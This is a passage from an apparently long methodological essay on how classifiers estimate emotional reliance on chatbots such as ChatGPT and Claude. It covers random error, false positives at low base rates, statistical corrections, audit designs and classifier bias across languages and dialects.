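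Neither the 2025 Character.AI study nor the one by Sehgal and colleagues compares labels with a scale of dependence on the chatbot. Adding one would not be difficult. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), for example, participants donated their histories and then filled in a survey on how often they used chatbots and what they used ChatGPT for, and a dozen more questions would have allowed a direct test.

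### How random error weakens a correlation

Even if a classifier and a questionnaire measure closely related things, their scores will agree less well than the things themselves, because both contain random error. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation between people that reflects real differences and not chance. If the errors are random and unrelated, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the classifier score × reliability of the questionnaire)

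This weakening is called attenuation. Suppose the true correlation between emotional cues in someone's chats and their dependence is 0.5, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and the classifier score has a reliability of 0.5. The researchers will observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.32.

A reliability of 0.5 for a classifier score is hypothetical but plausible, because rare cues give unstable scores. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial had about 32 conversations each. A person who shows a cue in 3 per cent of their conversations in the long run has a 38 per cent chance of not showing it in any of 32. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would then give them the same score as someone who never shows the cue. Researchers could estimate the reliability by randomly splitting each person's conversations in half and checking how well the scores from the two halves agree.

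Attenuation is a good reason not to dismiss a modest correlation, but it can't easily explain why the trial showed no pattern for dependence. With 981 participants, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation larger than about 0.06. If the questionnaire's reliability were 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to that level only if the classifier score's reliability were below 0.02. Scores that close to pure noise could hardly have tracked loneliness, as these did. Attenuation could more easily hide a weak link. With the reliabilities in the example, a true correlation of 0.1 would appear as 0.06, which would probably go unnoticed in a chart of group averages.

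Researchers can also use the formula to estimate the true correlation, by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The result estimates how closely the two constructs are related, not how well the existing classifier works. A developer who uses the classifier's scores is still relying on the observed correlation of 0.32. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a user in the top half of the classifier scores then has about a 60 per cent chance of being in the top half for dependence. The formula accounts only for random error. If a classifier consistently mistakes role-play for attachment, the correlation could come out too low or too high, depending on how dependent the role-players are.

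### When the questionnaire is the problem

A questionnaire may be wrong when it disagrees with a classifier. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week whether they felt dependent on them, and 74 agreed. The participants also answered items from existing scales, including the two that the OpenAI and MIT trial used for emotional dependence and problematic use. On every dependence scale, the overall scores were on the "disagree" side both for the group that felt dependent and for the group that did not. Even among those who called themselves dependent, the median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the lowest possible.

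Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match how young adults understand dependence. The mismatch is greater in how high people score than in how they rank against each other. Several items correlated with participants' own sense of dependence at roughly 0.4 to 0.5, so a classifier that ranks users by dependence could still be compared with such a scale. The scale would be a poor basis for estimating how many users are dependent, since about a quarter of this sample would count as dependent by their own account and far fewer by their scores. If a developer adjusted a classifier's threshold to match a survey, the published rate would depend on which survey question the developer chose.

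The scales could also be accurate. Many participants used "dependent" to describe how they got through coursework, wrote code or made decisions, and only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for company. A student who can't pass mathematics without ChatGPT may truthfully deny being emotionally dependent on it. But the two kinds of reliance can overlap. One participant felt the need to consult a chatbot before making a decision, and to talk to one to calm down when anxious.

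A questionnaire that asks separately about reliance for decisions and for companionship would be a better criterion. The LLM-D12, used in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version* (2026), has items on decisions, such as feeling less confident without the chatbot, and on companionship, such as treating it as a genuine companion or sharing details of one's private life. The two companionship examples closely resemble behaviours that Nguyen and colleagues looked for in their companion-app chats. Researchers could ask users whether they treat a chatbot as a companion and check whether a classifier finds the same behaviour in their conversations. They could also use the decision items to test whether emotional classifiers miss people who rely on chatbots mainly for advice.

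Milton and colleagues also found that how often participants used chatbots correlated at 0.53 with their sense of dependence, slightly higher than any scale item in the published tables. Session length showed no such correlation. A study that controls for use should therefore include how often people open the chatbot as well as how long they spend on it, which the OpenAI and MIT trial measured.

Even with better questions, some people won't recognise their own dependence, and others will recognise it but not admit it. This may weaken the agreement between questionnaires and classifiers, but it may also inflate it. A lonely person who tells ChatGPT about their loneliness will probably also report it on a questionnaire, while a more guarded person may do neither. The classifier's label will match the questionnaire answer in both cases, but for the guarded person both will be wrong. Agreement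 would then partly reflect how open people are, and it would exaggerate how well either measure detects loneliness. A partner's account or an interview with a clinician would help, because neither depends as heavily on what the user chooses to write.

Researchers who tried to predict mental illness from social media faced a similar problem because they seldom had access to diagnoses. Many instead trained their models on proxy labels, such as users' public statements that they had a condition, although people who announce a diagnosis online are not typical of everyone who has one. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala and colleagues (2019) tested models trained this way on data from actual patients, and the models did poorly.

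Similarly, users who tell a chatbot that they can't cope without it may not be typical of all users who can't cope without it. A developer who refines a classifier until it matches the survey question about friendship could end up with one that is good at detecting people who talk openly about their feelings for ChatGPT. To find out whether it also detects reliant users who are less open, researchers would need to recruit people whose reliance a clinician had assessed without seeing their chats, then run the classifier on those people's conversations.

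## False positives when emotional reliance is rare

A classifier could do well in testing and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common emotional reliance is. If 0.15 per cent of users are emotionally reliant, there are more than 600 other users for each one the classifier should find. Even a small error rate among those other users can produce more false flags than correct ones.

### The published rates

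The main published rates come from OpenAI's announcement of October 2025 and Anthropic's analysis of conversations from December 2025. Later figures describe a much broader behaviour, asking a chatbot for advice. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them by unique user to leave about 639,000, and ran a classifier for requests for personal guidance. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) reports that the classifier found such requests in about 6 per cent. It also reports that users ask for life advice in about 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations, a figure from an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to *The New York Times*.

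| Chatbot and date | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, published October 2025 | Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% of users active in a week |
| ChatGPT, published October 2025 | Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.03% of messages |
| Claude, December 2025 | Severe attachment | 1 in 1,200 conversations (0.08%) |
| Claude, December 2025 | Severe reliance or dependency | 1 in 2,500 conversations (0.04%) |
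| Claude, March and April 2026 | Requests for personal guidance | About 6% of conversations |
| ChatGPT, reported in 2026 | Requests for life advice | About 15% of conversations |

Asking for advice about a quarrel is not a sign of reliance, so the last two rows don't show that reliance has grown. The newer scores in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 don't show it either, because they measure the chatbot's replies, not its users' behavior. OpenAI warns in the card that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

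The rates for attachment are also hard to compare, because OpenAI reports a share of users and Anthropic a share of conversations. Suppose the average Claude user has five conversations a week. If every conversation with severe attachment came from a different person, 1 in 1,200 conversations would mean 0.42 per cent of weekly users. If the attached users showed it in all five of their conversations, it would mean 0.08 per cent. OpenAI's 0.15 per cent lies between the two, so we can't tell which chatbot has a larger share of attached users, even if both companies meant the same thing by attachment.

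The rate also depends on the severity cut-off. Anthropic found moderate attachment in roughly 1 in 450 to 500 conversations, and moderate reliance about as often. Counting these along with the severe cases would raise the rate from 0.08 to about 0.3 per cent for attachment and from 0.04 to about 0.25 per cent for reliance.

OpenAI warns that the relevant conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change its figures, and that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. In a footnote, it compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It doesn't report how many, or whether it subtracted them before publishing the rates.

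### How a few errors swamp a low rate

Suppose that 0.15 per cent of users really are emotionally reliant, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. For a million users, the results would be:

| | Reliant | Not reliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

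Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 12 per cent. The classifier flags 1.13 per cent of users, over seven times the true rate of emotional reliance.

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With a base rate of 15 per cent, about the reported share of ChatGPT conversations that ask for life advice, 94 per cent of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Its flags are much less reliable when the behaviour is rare.

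When the behaviour is rare, specificity affects the raw rate far more than sensitivity does. In the example, a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent would lower the raw rate by 0.015 percentage points, while a fall in specificity from 99 to 98 per cent would raise it by about one percentage point, more than 60 times as much.

A classifier with a specificity of about 99 per cent would flag about 1 per cent of users even if nobody was reliant, so OpenAI's 0.15 per cent can't be the raw output of such a classifier. If 0.15 per cent is a raw rate, false alarms can make up at most 0.15 per cent of users, so the specificity must be at least 99.85 per cent. Even with a specificity of 99.9 per cent, two thirds of the flagged users would not be reliant.

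The same reasoning applies to Sharma and colleagues' classifiers for actualised disempowerment. The classifiers flagged few conversations, so false alarms must be rare among all conversations, but they could still make up most of the flagged ones.

In the team's main analysis, the screener passed only 110,233 of the 1,499,397 conversations to the larger model, so there were far fewer that the larger model could wrongly flag. The team suggests that screening may lower the false-positive rate but did not formally evaluate this.

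Even after screening, a small error rate could account for most of the published figure. That figure, one in 2,500 conversations, amounts to about 600 graded as showing severe reliance. If the larger model wrongly gave that grade to 0.5 per cent of the conversations it received, it would produce about 550 false positives. The team checked the model against human grades on 50 conversations, which is far too few to rule this out. A model with that error rate would have a 78 per cent chance of making no such mistake in 50 conversations.

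### Where the errors come from

Fiction is an obvious source of false positives. Sharma and colleagues had a language model summarise groups of similar conversations that their classifiers had flagged, and some of the summaries describe role-play. One group, graded as moderate vulnerability, consists of long stories about characters who are suicidal, abused or panicking. The users kept control of the story and occasionally pointed out that it was fiction. But two of them also disclosed real distress or used the story to work through trauma, so treating the whole group as false positives would also have been a mistake.

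Classifiers can also put writing tasks in the wrong category. Another group in the same study, graded as having moderate potential for distorted actions, had Claude write complete news articles, mostly on military and political subjects. They delegated the writing, but it's hard to see what personal decision they handed over. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a similar example from a test of hateful content. The company traced a low score to requests to translate hateful text, which do not break its rules.

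A classifier for emotional reliance could wrongly flag a chat in which a daughter asks ChatGPT to polish a letter from her father that includes the line "I don't know how I'd get through the week without our talks." The line is sincere, but it expresses the father's reliance on his daughter, not her reliance on ChatGPT. The exclusions in EmoClassifiersV1 cover stories and images, and a model might not extend them to letters, translations or a child's chat with a companion app that a worried parent pastes in.

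Thanks are easier to classify, but they are common. If 5 per cent of conversations end with warm thanks and a classifier mistakes one in a hundred of these for reliance, those false positives alone make up 0.05 per cent of all conversations, which is higher than Anthropic's published rate for severe reliance. Frustration with code can also be misclassified as reliance. Software development accounts for about 40 per cent of Claude conversations, so an error in one out of every thousand would add 0.04 percentage points to the measured rate. A screener helps most with these conversations because it can discard nearly all of them before they reach the main classifier.

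Many of the flagged conversations are probably real cases. The summaries for severe reliance describe people who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, panicked about message limits, or kept track of anniversaries with a chatbot they considered a spouse. If the summaries are accurate, few readers would call these false alarms. But the model that graded the conversations also wrote the descriptions behind the summaries. If it graded a pretend marriage as a real one, it could easily have described it that way too.

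Missed cases are harder to find than false positives because there is no flagged conversation to summarise. Most of the heavy users whom OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied seldom triggered a classifier. Some probably just found ChatGPT useful, while others may have relied on it emotionally without mentioning attachment. The classifiers would label both groups the same way.

The screener also misses about a tenth of moderate and severe cases, but that would have little effect on a published rate. Users who never mention their reliance could have a much larger effect. If they made up half of the reliant users in the example, and the classifier caught 90 per cent of the rest, its overall sensitivity would be 45 per cent and only 6 per cent of its flags would be correct.

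### Correcting the rate

If researchers know how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake, they can work backwards from the raw rate to the true one. The raw rate has two parts, the real cases that the classifier catches and the false alarms:

raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

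This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. In the example, it gives (0.01134 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0015, the true rate of 0.15 per cent.

Researchers have recently applied the formula to language models that judge text. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses it to correct estimates of how often a model's answers are right, and adds a confidence interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula as above and estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a smaller collection that people have also labelled.

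The correction works well when the behaviour is common, but when it is rare, a slight error in the estimated specificity can make the corrected rate badly wrong. The table shows what happens when researchers assume a specificity of 99 per cent and are slightly wrong. The true rate of the behaviour is 0.15 per cent in every row.

| Real specificity | Raw rate | Corrected rate, assuming 99% |
|---|---|---|
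| 99.2% | 0.93% | −0.07% |
| 99.0% | 1.13% | 0.15% |
| 98.8% | 1.33% | 0.37% |

In the top row, the classifier produces fewer false alarms than the researchers assume, so they subtract too many and estimate a negative number of reliant users. In the bottom row, they subtract too few, and the corrected rate is two and a half times the true rate. An error in the assumed sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 80 per cent instead of 90 would change the result only from 0.15 to 0.17 per cent.

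*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, Youden's J, is small, as it is when a classifier does little better than guessing. In this example J is high, at 0.89, but the result is still unstable because the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, 1.13 and 1.00 per cent.

Researchers are usually far from the precision they would need, as a real calibration set shows. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 96.8 per cent. With that specificity, the correction sets any raw rate below 3.2 per cent to zero. This is tolerable for a fairly common attribute, but the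 same calibration would reduce a raw rate of 0.15 per cent to zero.

Because the estimate is based on only three errors, the false-positive rate in that study could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to about 9 per cent. To account for this uncertainty, the researchers recalculated the correction 10,000 times, drawing new values for the sensitivity and specificity each time. They also resampled whole papers rather than individual pairs, because pairs from the same paper tend to be alike. A study of chat logs should resample users for the same reason.

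The correction can also fail when a classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined language models that check automated agents handling transactions. In one batch, the model reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. When the raw rate is zero, the formula can only return zero or a negative number, so it recovers none of these defects. The paper also warns that sensitivity must be measured on the same unit as the raw rate, so a developer can't correct a per-user rate with a sensitivity measured on messages.

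### Deciding what to read

Instead of guessing the classifier's specificity, a developer can try to show that false alarms are too rare to matter. Suppose it wants to falsely flag no more than 0.015 per cent of users, a tenth of the true rate in the example. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent, about nine in ten flags would then be right. To show that false alarms are this rare, the developer needs to run the classifier on a sample of people known not to be reliant and count how many it flags.

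If the false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms among *n* people who are not emotionally reliant is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For *f* = 0.015 per cent, this chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 20,000. The developer therefore needs to test about 20,000 such people without a false alarm before it can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 0.015 per cent. If the classifier flags one of them, the sample has to grow to about 32,000 with no further false alarms.

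Estimating the specificity well enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction can take even more work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests splitting the calibration set between positive and negative cases in the proportion that gives the shortest confidence interval. In the example, with 99 per cent specificity, the best proportion is about one reliant user for every 220 others. Even with that split, estimating the corrected rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take roughly 190,000 non-reliant users.

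Reading the chats of a random sample of flagged users takes much less work. If readers check 400 of the 11,335 and confirm 48, or 12 per cent, the developer can multiply that 12 per cent by the raw rate to estimate that about 0.14 per cent of all users are both flagged and reliant, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.17 per cent. The developer doesn't need to know the specificity, because readers have counted the false alarms in the sample.

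Checking only flagged users leaves out the reliant users that the classifier missed. To find them, human readers also have to check some unflagged users, but a simple random sample is inefficient because so few of these users are reliant. A *stratified* audit divides users into groups and samples more heavily from those likely to include more reliant users. One such group could be near misses, such as users whose messages the classifier labelled "unsure". The table gives an invented example for a million users.

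| Group | Users | Read | Judged reliant | Estimated reliant users in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11,335 | 400 | 48 | 1,360 |
| Near misses | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 968,665 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for each group is the share of its sample that readers judged reliant, multiplied by the size of the group. The estimates add up to 1,460 users, or 0.146 per cent, and required reading the chats of only 2,400 people.

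The estimate is weakest in the bottom row, where each person whose chats were read represents 969 others. One reliant user there would raise the estimate by two thirds, to 0.24 per cent. Finding none is compatible with a true share of up to 0.3 per cent of the group, or about 2,900 people. The developer could read chats from more people in this group or divide it further, for example by separating out the heaviest users.

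Human readers also make mistakes, as their modest agreement with each other suggests. If they wrongly judge one ordinary user in a thousand to be reliant, they will produce an average of one false positive in the bottom row. A second reader should therefore check every positive in that group before it counts towards the rate.

### Combining human and machine labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of machine labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and a refined version, PPI++, followed in 2024. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the refined estimate for a language-model judge as:

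estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate for everyone − machine rate in the sample)

Both people and the classifier have labelled a random sample of users. If the classifier flags a larger share of this sample than of users in general, the sample probably contains too many reliant users by chance, so the formula lowers the rate estimated from the human labels. The number λ controls the size of the adjustment.

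Suppose readers judge 18 of 10,000 users reliant, or 0.18 per cent. The classifier flags 1.25 per cent of those 10,000 users and 1.13 per cent of all users. If the difference between these two rates is given a weight of λ = 0.12, the estimate is 0.18 + 0.12 × (1.13 − 1.25) ≈ 0.17 per cent, which is slightly closer to the truth.

The best value of λ is small here because most of the flags are wrong. If λ were 1, the noise from false alarms would make the variance of the estimate almost seven times as large as with the human labels alone. With the best λ, the machine labels reduce the variance by about 11 per cent, about as much as reading the chats of 12 per cent more users would, so a million machine labels would save very little human work.

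Combining machine labels with human labels can correct for a bad classifier's errors, but it improves precision much only when the classifier is good. If the classifier falsely flagged only 0.015 per cent of the users who are not reliant, its labels would be worth as much as having people read the chats of about five times as many users.

Prediction-powered inference also needs human labels from the population whose rate the developer wants to estimate. With the Rogan–Gladen formula, researchers can in principle reuse a classifier's error rates for a different chatbot, as long as the classifier makes mistakes equally often on both. This helps a company that can't read ordinary conversations, but the assumption may well be false. Error rates can differ between languages, and conversations that users submit as feedback differ from the rest.

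*Design-based supervised learning*, a method for social scientists who analyse text with machine labels, extends the approach to samples in which some users' chats were more likely to be read than others. Each user's score starts as the classifier's label, 1 or 0. If people have read the user's chats, the researchers subtract the machine label from the human label, divide the difference by the user's probability of being sampled, and add the result to the score.

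In the stratified example, a flagged user had a 3.5 per cent chance of entering the sample, so each false alarm that readers find subtracts about 28 from the total. A near miss had a 5 per cent chance, so each missed case found in that group adds 20. These corrections reduce the total from the classifier's 11,335 flags to 1,460, the same as before. The advantage of this method is that it gives each user a corrected score, which researchers can use in further analysis, such as a regression that tests whether reliance rises with hours of use. Uncorrected labels could give a misleading answer because the classifier has more chances to make a mistake about people who use a chatbot more.

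All of these methods correct the machine labels towards the human ones. If the readers see only transcripts, they will miss users who never mention their reliance, and the corrected rate will leave those users out. A developer could instead survey a random sample of users and treat their answers as the human label, but the machine labels would then add less precision. With a correlation of 0.32 between classifier and questionnaire, as in the earlier example of attenuation, they would reduce the variance by only about 10 per cent.

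### How much error is tolerable

A classifier that is too inaccurate for one purpose may be good enough for another. Researchers who compare groups don't need the rates to be right, as long as the classifier makes mistakes equally often in each group. The false alarms then largely cancel out when they subtract one rate from the other:

difference in raw rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in true rates

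Suppose that 0.15 per cent of one group and 0.30 per cent of another are reliant. The example classifier would flag 1.13 per cent of the first and 1.27 per cent of the second. The difference, 0.13 percentage points before rounding, is close to the true difference of 0.15. But anyone who calculates the ratio of the flagged rates will conclude that reliance is 12 per cent more common in the second group, when it is twice as common.

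False alarms also add noise, so a study needs more people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, a study would need about 16,000 people in each group with a perfect classifier and about 105,000 with the example classifier. OpenAI has enough users for that, but a trial with 981 participants would be too small with either classifier.

The comparison is invalid if the classifier's false-positive rate differs between the groups. A gap of 0.2 percentage points between those rates would be larger than the real difference in reliance, and could make the group with less reliance appear to have more. Such a gap is quite likely when one group has longer conversations or does more role-play.

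A published rate has to be accurate in absolute terms, because people will multiply it by the number of users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that millions of people a week send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so a rate of 0.15 per cent for signs of attachment means about 1.2 million people. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of users, about 800,000 of those 1.2 million would be false positives.

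Sharma and colleagues do a similar multiplication, assuming 100 million conversations a day and estimating that 300,000 of them would involve severe vulnerability. Such totals help readers see why a low rate may matter, but they also include the classifier's mistakes, which readers may take for people in trouble. Companies should publish the raw rate, the corrected rate and the size of the audit behind the correction, so that readers can judge how much of the total is real. A corrected interval from 0.05 to 0.30 per cent would be more informative than a single figure of 0.15 per cent, though less quotable.

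Acting on one person requires a different calculation. Suppose that a false alarm has a cost *F*, that leaving a real case alone has a cost *M*, and that acting prevents this second cost entirely. It is then worth acting on a flag when:

positive predictive value > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If ignoring a real case is 20 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, acting on flags makes sense when more than about 5 per cent of them are correct. The example classifier is well above that threshold, at 12 per cent. If ignoring a real case is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25 per cent, and acting on the classifier's flags no longer makes sense.

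OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes plans for two actions in which false alarms would have very different consequences. When the system detects signs of acute distress, it would send the conversation to a reasoning model, which spends longer working out its reply. A false alarm would use some extra computing time and perhaps slow the answer, so a low positive predictive value is acceptable. The system would also notify parents when it detects that their teenager is in acute distress. A false alarm there could damage a family's trust or reveal something the teenager had chosen to keep private, although missing a suicidal teenager would be far worse.

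Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports on tests in which Common Sense Media, a non-profit, used more than a dozen accounts to hold conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The group found that ChatGPT for Teens often alerted parents late or not at all, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after parents link their accounts, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that none of these produced a timely alert.

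A dozen accounts are far too few to estimate a false-positive rate, but they can reveal poor sensitivity. If only six of them had working alerts and none of those six triggered an alert in time, a sensitivity above about 40 per cent would be hard to believe, provided the test conversations resembled real ones. Waiting for weeks of evidence would reduce false alarms, but the delay is too risky when the danger is immediate.

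Emotional reliance usually develops slowly, so a system could wait for more evidence before intervening. It would also need to wait, because the harm from a mistaken intervention is fairly large compared with the benefit of intervening a week earlier. If ChatGPT used the example classifier to tell people that they seemed too attached, about 9 million of its 800 million weekly users would get the message, and 8 million of those 9 million would not have this problem.

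OpenAI already uses a milder measure that doesn't require judging anyone's attachment: a reminder to take a break during long sessions. Geo News reports that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some would have stopped anyway, and OpenAI's figure doesn't compare these sessions with similar ones that had no reminder. But an unnecessary reminder takes only a few seconds of a person's time.

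## Languages, dialects and cultures

Phang and colleagues analysed only conversations in English, and their closer study of about 6,000 heavy users included only people who held more than 80 per cent of their conversations in English. Their findings about these users, including how the classifiers' labels compare with survey answers, therefore apply to people who use ChatGPT mainly in English.

The filter was a reasonable precaution, because a prompt that works in English may not work in Korean. But it can distort the scores of the bilingual users who remain. A Filipino nurse in London might ask ChatGPT about shift rotas in English and write in Tagalog about missing her children. If one in six of her conversations is in Tagalog, she stays in the study, but the filter removes her most emotional conversations, so she appears to use ChatGPT mainly for practical help. Another user might find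 it easier to discuss a divorce in English, their second language, and the filter could make that person look more emotional than they are.

Sharma and colleagues describe their main sample as randomly selected consumer traffic, which presumably includes many languages. One of their summaries of flagged conversations mentions an instruction to "send at 18h", a time format common in French and Portuguese but rare in English. But their human labeller graded 50 conversations, all in English, so the check provides no evidence of how well Claude Opus grades attachment in Portuguese.

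Classifier errors in languages other than English could noticeably change the published rates. If a third of the sample was not in English, and the classifier wrongly graded an extra 0.05 per cent of those conversations as severe reliance, the errors would add about 0.017 percentage points to an overall rate of only 0.04 per cent. Similarly, if OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show heightened attachment covers users in every language, it averages over some languages in which the classifier may work well and others in which it may hardly work at all.

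### When the same state gets a different label

A measure has *measurement invariance* if people with the same level of an attribute get the same score, on average, whatever group they belong to. For a classifier that answers yes or no, the condition is:

P(yes | user's true state, group) = P(yes | user's true state)

The classifier should be equally likely to flag two users as reliant if both are reliant or neither is, whatever their language or background. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore have to be the same in every group, although reliance itself can be more common in one group than in another.

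Endearments can break this condition. In parts of northern England, people call strangers "love", and a man from Leeds who types "cheers, love" to ChatGPT is probably being no more affectionate than a Londoner who types "thanks". The Affectionate Language classifier could flag the first message but not the second. Polite phrases cause similar trouble. Japanese speakers often end a shared task with *otsukaresama*, which acknowledges the other person's hard work, and a model that translates it literally may label a routine phrase as heartfelt appreciation.

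A classifier that relies heavily on the titles people use for an AI will find too much authority projection among people whose language requires titles. In the summaries by Sharma and colleagues, users with moderate authority projection call Claude "Sensei" or "Maestro", and some with severe authority projection call it "Shifu". *Sensei* is an ordinary title for teachers and doctors in Japan, and people in China may call a taxi driver *shifu*. The users in these summaries also deferred to Claude on important decisions or asked its permission to do things, so the grades may well be right.

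People also differ in how openly they describe distress. One person writes "I'm so lonely", while another, brought up not to complain, writes that the flat is quiet and she isn't sleeping. They may be equally lonely, but a classifier is much more likely to flag the first message.

Norms about confiding can change what a sentence reveals about the user. Sharma and colleagues illustrate one group of moderately attached users with the remark "I can't tell any real person this". A gay man in a country that imprisons gay men could write that on his first day with Claude. The remark would be evidence of the danger he faces, but it might not indicate any attachment to Claude.

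The table shows how such differences could affect a published rate. It uses two invented groups, each with 100,000 users, of whom 0.5 per cent are reliant.

| | Speakers of language A | Speakers of language B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant users | 500 | 500 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 99% | 98% |
| Reliant users flagged | 450 | 300 |
| Other users flagged | 995 | 1,990 |
| Share of all users flagged | 1.4% | 2.3% |

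Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that reliance is about 60 per cent more common among speakers of language B. If the company offered help to everyone the classifier flagged, it would reach fewer reliant speakers of language B and bother twice as many people who didn't need help.

Correcting the rates for false positives doesn't solve the problem if the company has measured the classifier's errors only in language A. Applying language A's error rates to language B gives an estimate of (0.0229 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) ≈ 1.45 per cent, almost three times the true rate.

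### Anger and joy in African American English

Error rates can differ this much even within one language. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared how well models recognise emotion in General American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. They scored tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014 for typical features of AAVE, such as "ain't got no". Annotators then labelled the emotions in 875 tweets, about half of them rich in these features. For the AAVE-rich tweets, the team used only the labels of three African American annotators who speak the dialect.

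Among tweets that contained no anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, wrongly detected it in 25 per cent of those in General American and 60 per cent of those in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). GPT-4o-mini, a prompted general-purpose model, made far fewer such mistakes overall, but it made them 2.8 times as often in AAVE as in General American. It also missed joy four times as often in AAVE.

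Averaging over all emotions would have hidden these differences. GPT-4o-mini's average positive predictive value was 0.55 on the whole sample and 0.57 on the AAVE tweets, and its average sensitivity was 0.70 and 0.69 respectively. Researchers therefore need to compare error rates between groups separately for each label.

Swearing seems to explain part of the gap. In AAVE, "I divorced his ass" can mean "I divorced him". Profanity affected the labels from models and from annotators who don't speak AAVE more than it affected the labels from AAVE speakers. The models also agreed more with the non-speakers than with the AAVE speakers about joy, anger and disgust. A developer who hired only non-speakers to check a classifier could overestimate its accuracy, because they would misinterpret the same messages that the model does.

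The comparison is imperfect because one or two people labelled each AAVE tweet, while an average of more than three labelled each of the others. But the difference in annotators probably doesn't explain the gap for anger. AAVE speakers tended to find more anger than the outsiders did, which should have left fewer tweets for a model to flag wrongly.

It's hard to predict from these tweets how a reliance classifier would do, because none of them is a message to a chatbot and anger is not reliance. A model that mistakes ordinary AAVE for anger might overcount distress about unavailability, because OpenAI's question about it also counts frustration. Classifiers for attachment may be less affected, because the models agreed better with AAVE speakers than with outsiders on Dorn and colleagues' category of love, which includes affection, longing and gratitude.

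Differences in grammar could also cause mistakes. In AAVE, "I be talking to you at night" describes a habit. A reliance classifier should detect habits, but a model that treats the sentence as a misspelt "I'm talking to you at night" will interpret it as describing a single evening.

Developers may not be able to fix such errors by adding examples to the prompt. Dorn and colleagues tried prompts with tweets that people who don't speak AAVE had misunderstood, plus explanations by AAVE speakers, but overall accuracy hardly changed. They also tested Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini further trained on more diverse texts. Its false alarms for anger were still 2.6 times as common in AAVE.

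When the team ran several models on all 2.7 million tweets, they found more anger in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents (a median correlation of 0.27). Given the errors in the labelled sample, the models probably created at least some of this correlation. The correlation alone would not prove bias, since people in some neighbourhoods may have more to be angry about. A company that compared emotional reliance between cities or countries would also risk mistaking classifier errors for real differences.

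### Emotion in other languages

Language models can write fluently in a language without judging emotions as its speakers would. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai et al., 2023) reports that ChatGPT reflected Western norms about emotion even when it responded to prompts in other languages. Models have since improved a great deal, but fluency is still poor evidence that a model can tell whether a Japanese user is being affectionate or merely polite.

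*CULEMO* (2025), a test of how well models understand emotion across cultures, instructs the model to answer as someone who lives in a given country. The researchers wrote the prompts in both English and the local language, and the prompt language significantly affected accuracy. Proprietary models were generally less sensitive to prompt language than open-source ones, especially in Spanish and German. GPT-4 reached 65 per cent accuracy for Mexico, and Ministral-8B, a small model, reached 72 per cent for Germany. Languages with little training text remained especially difficult.

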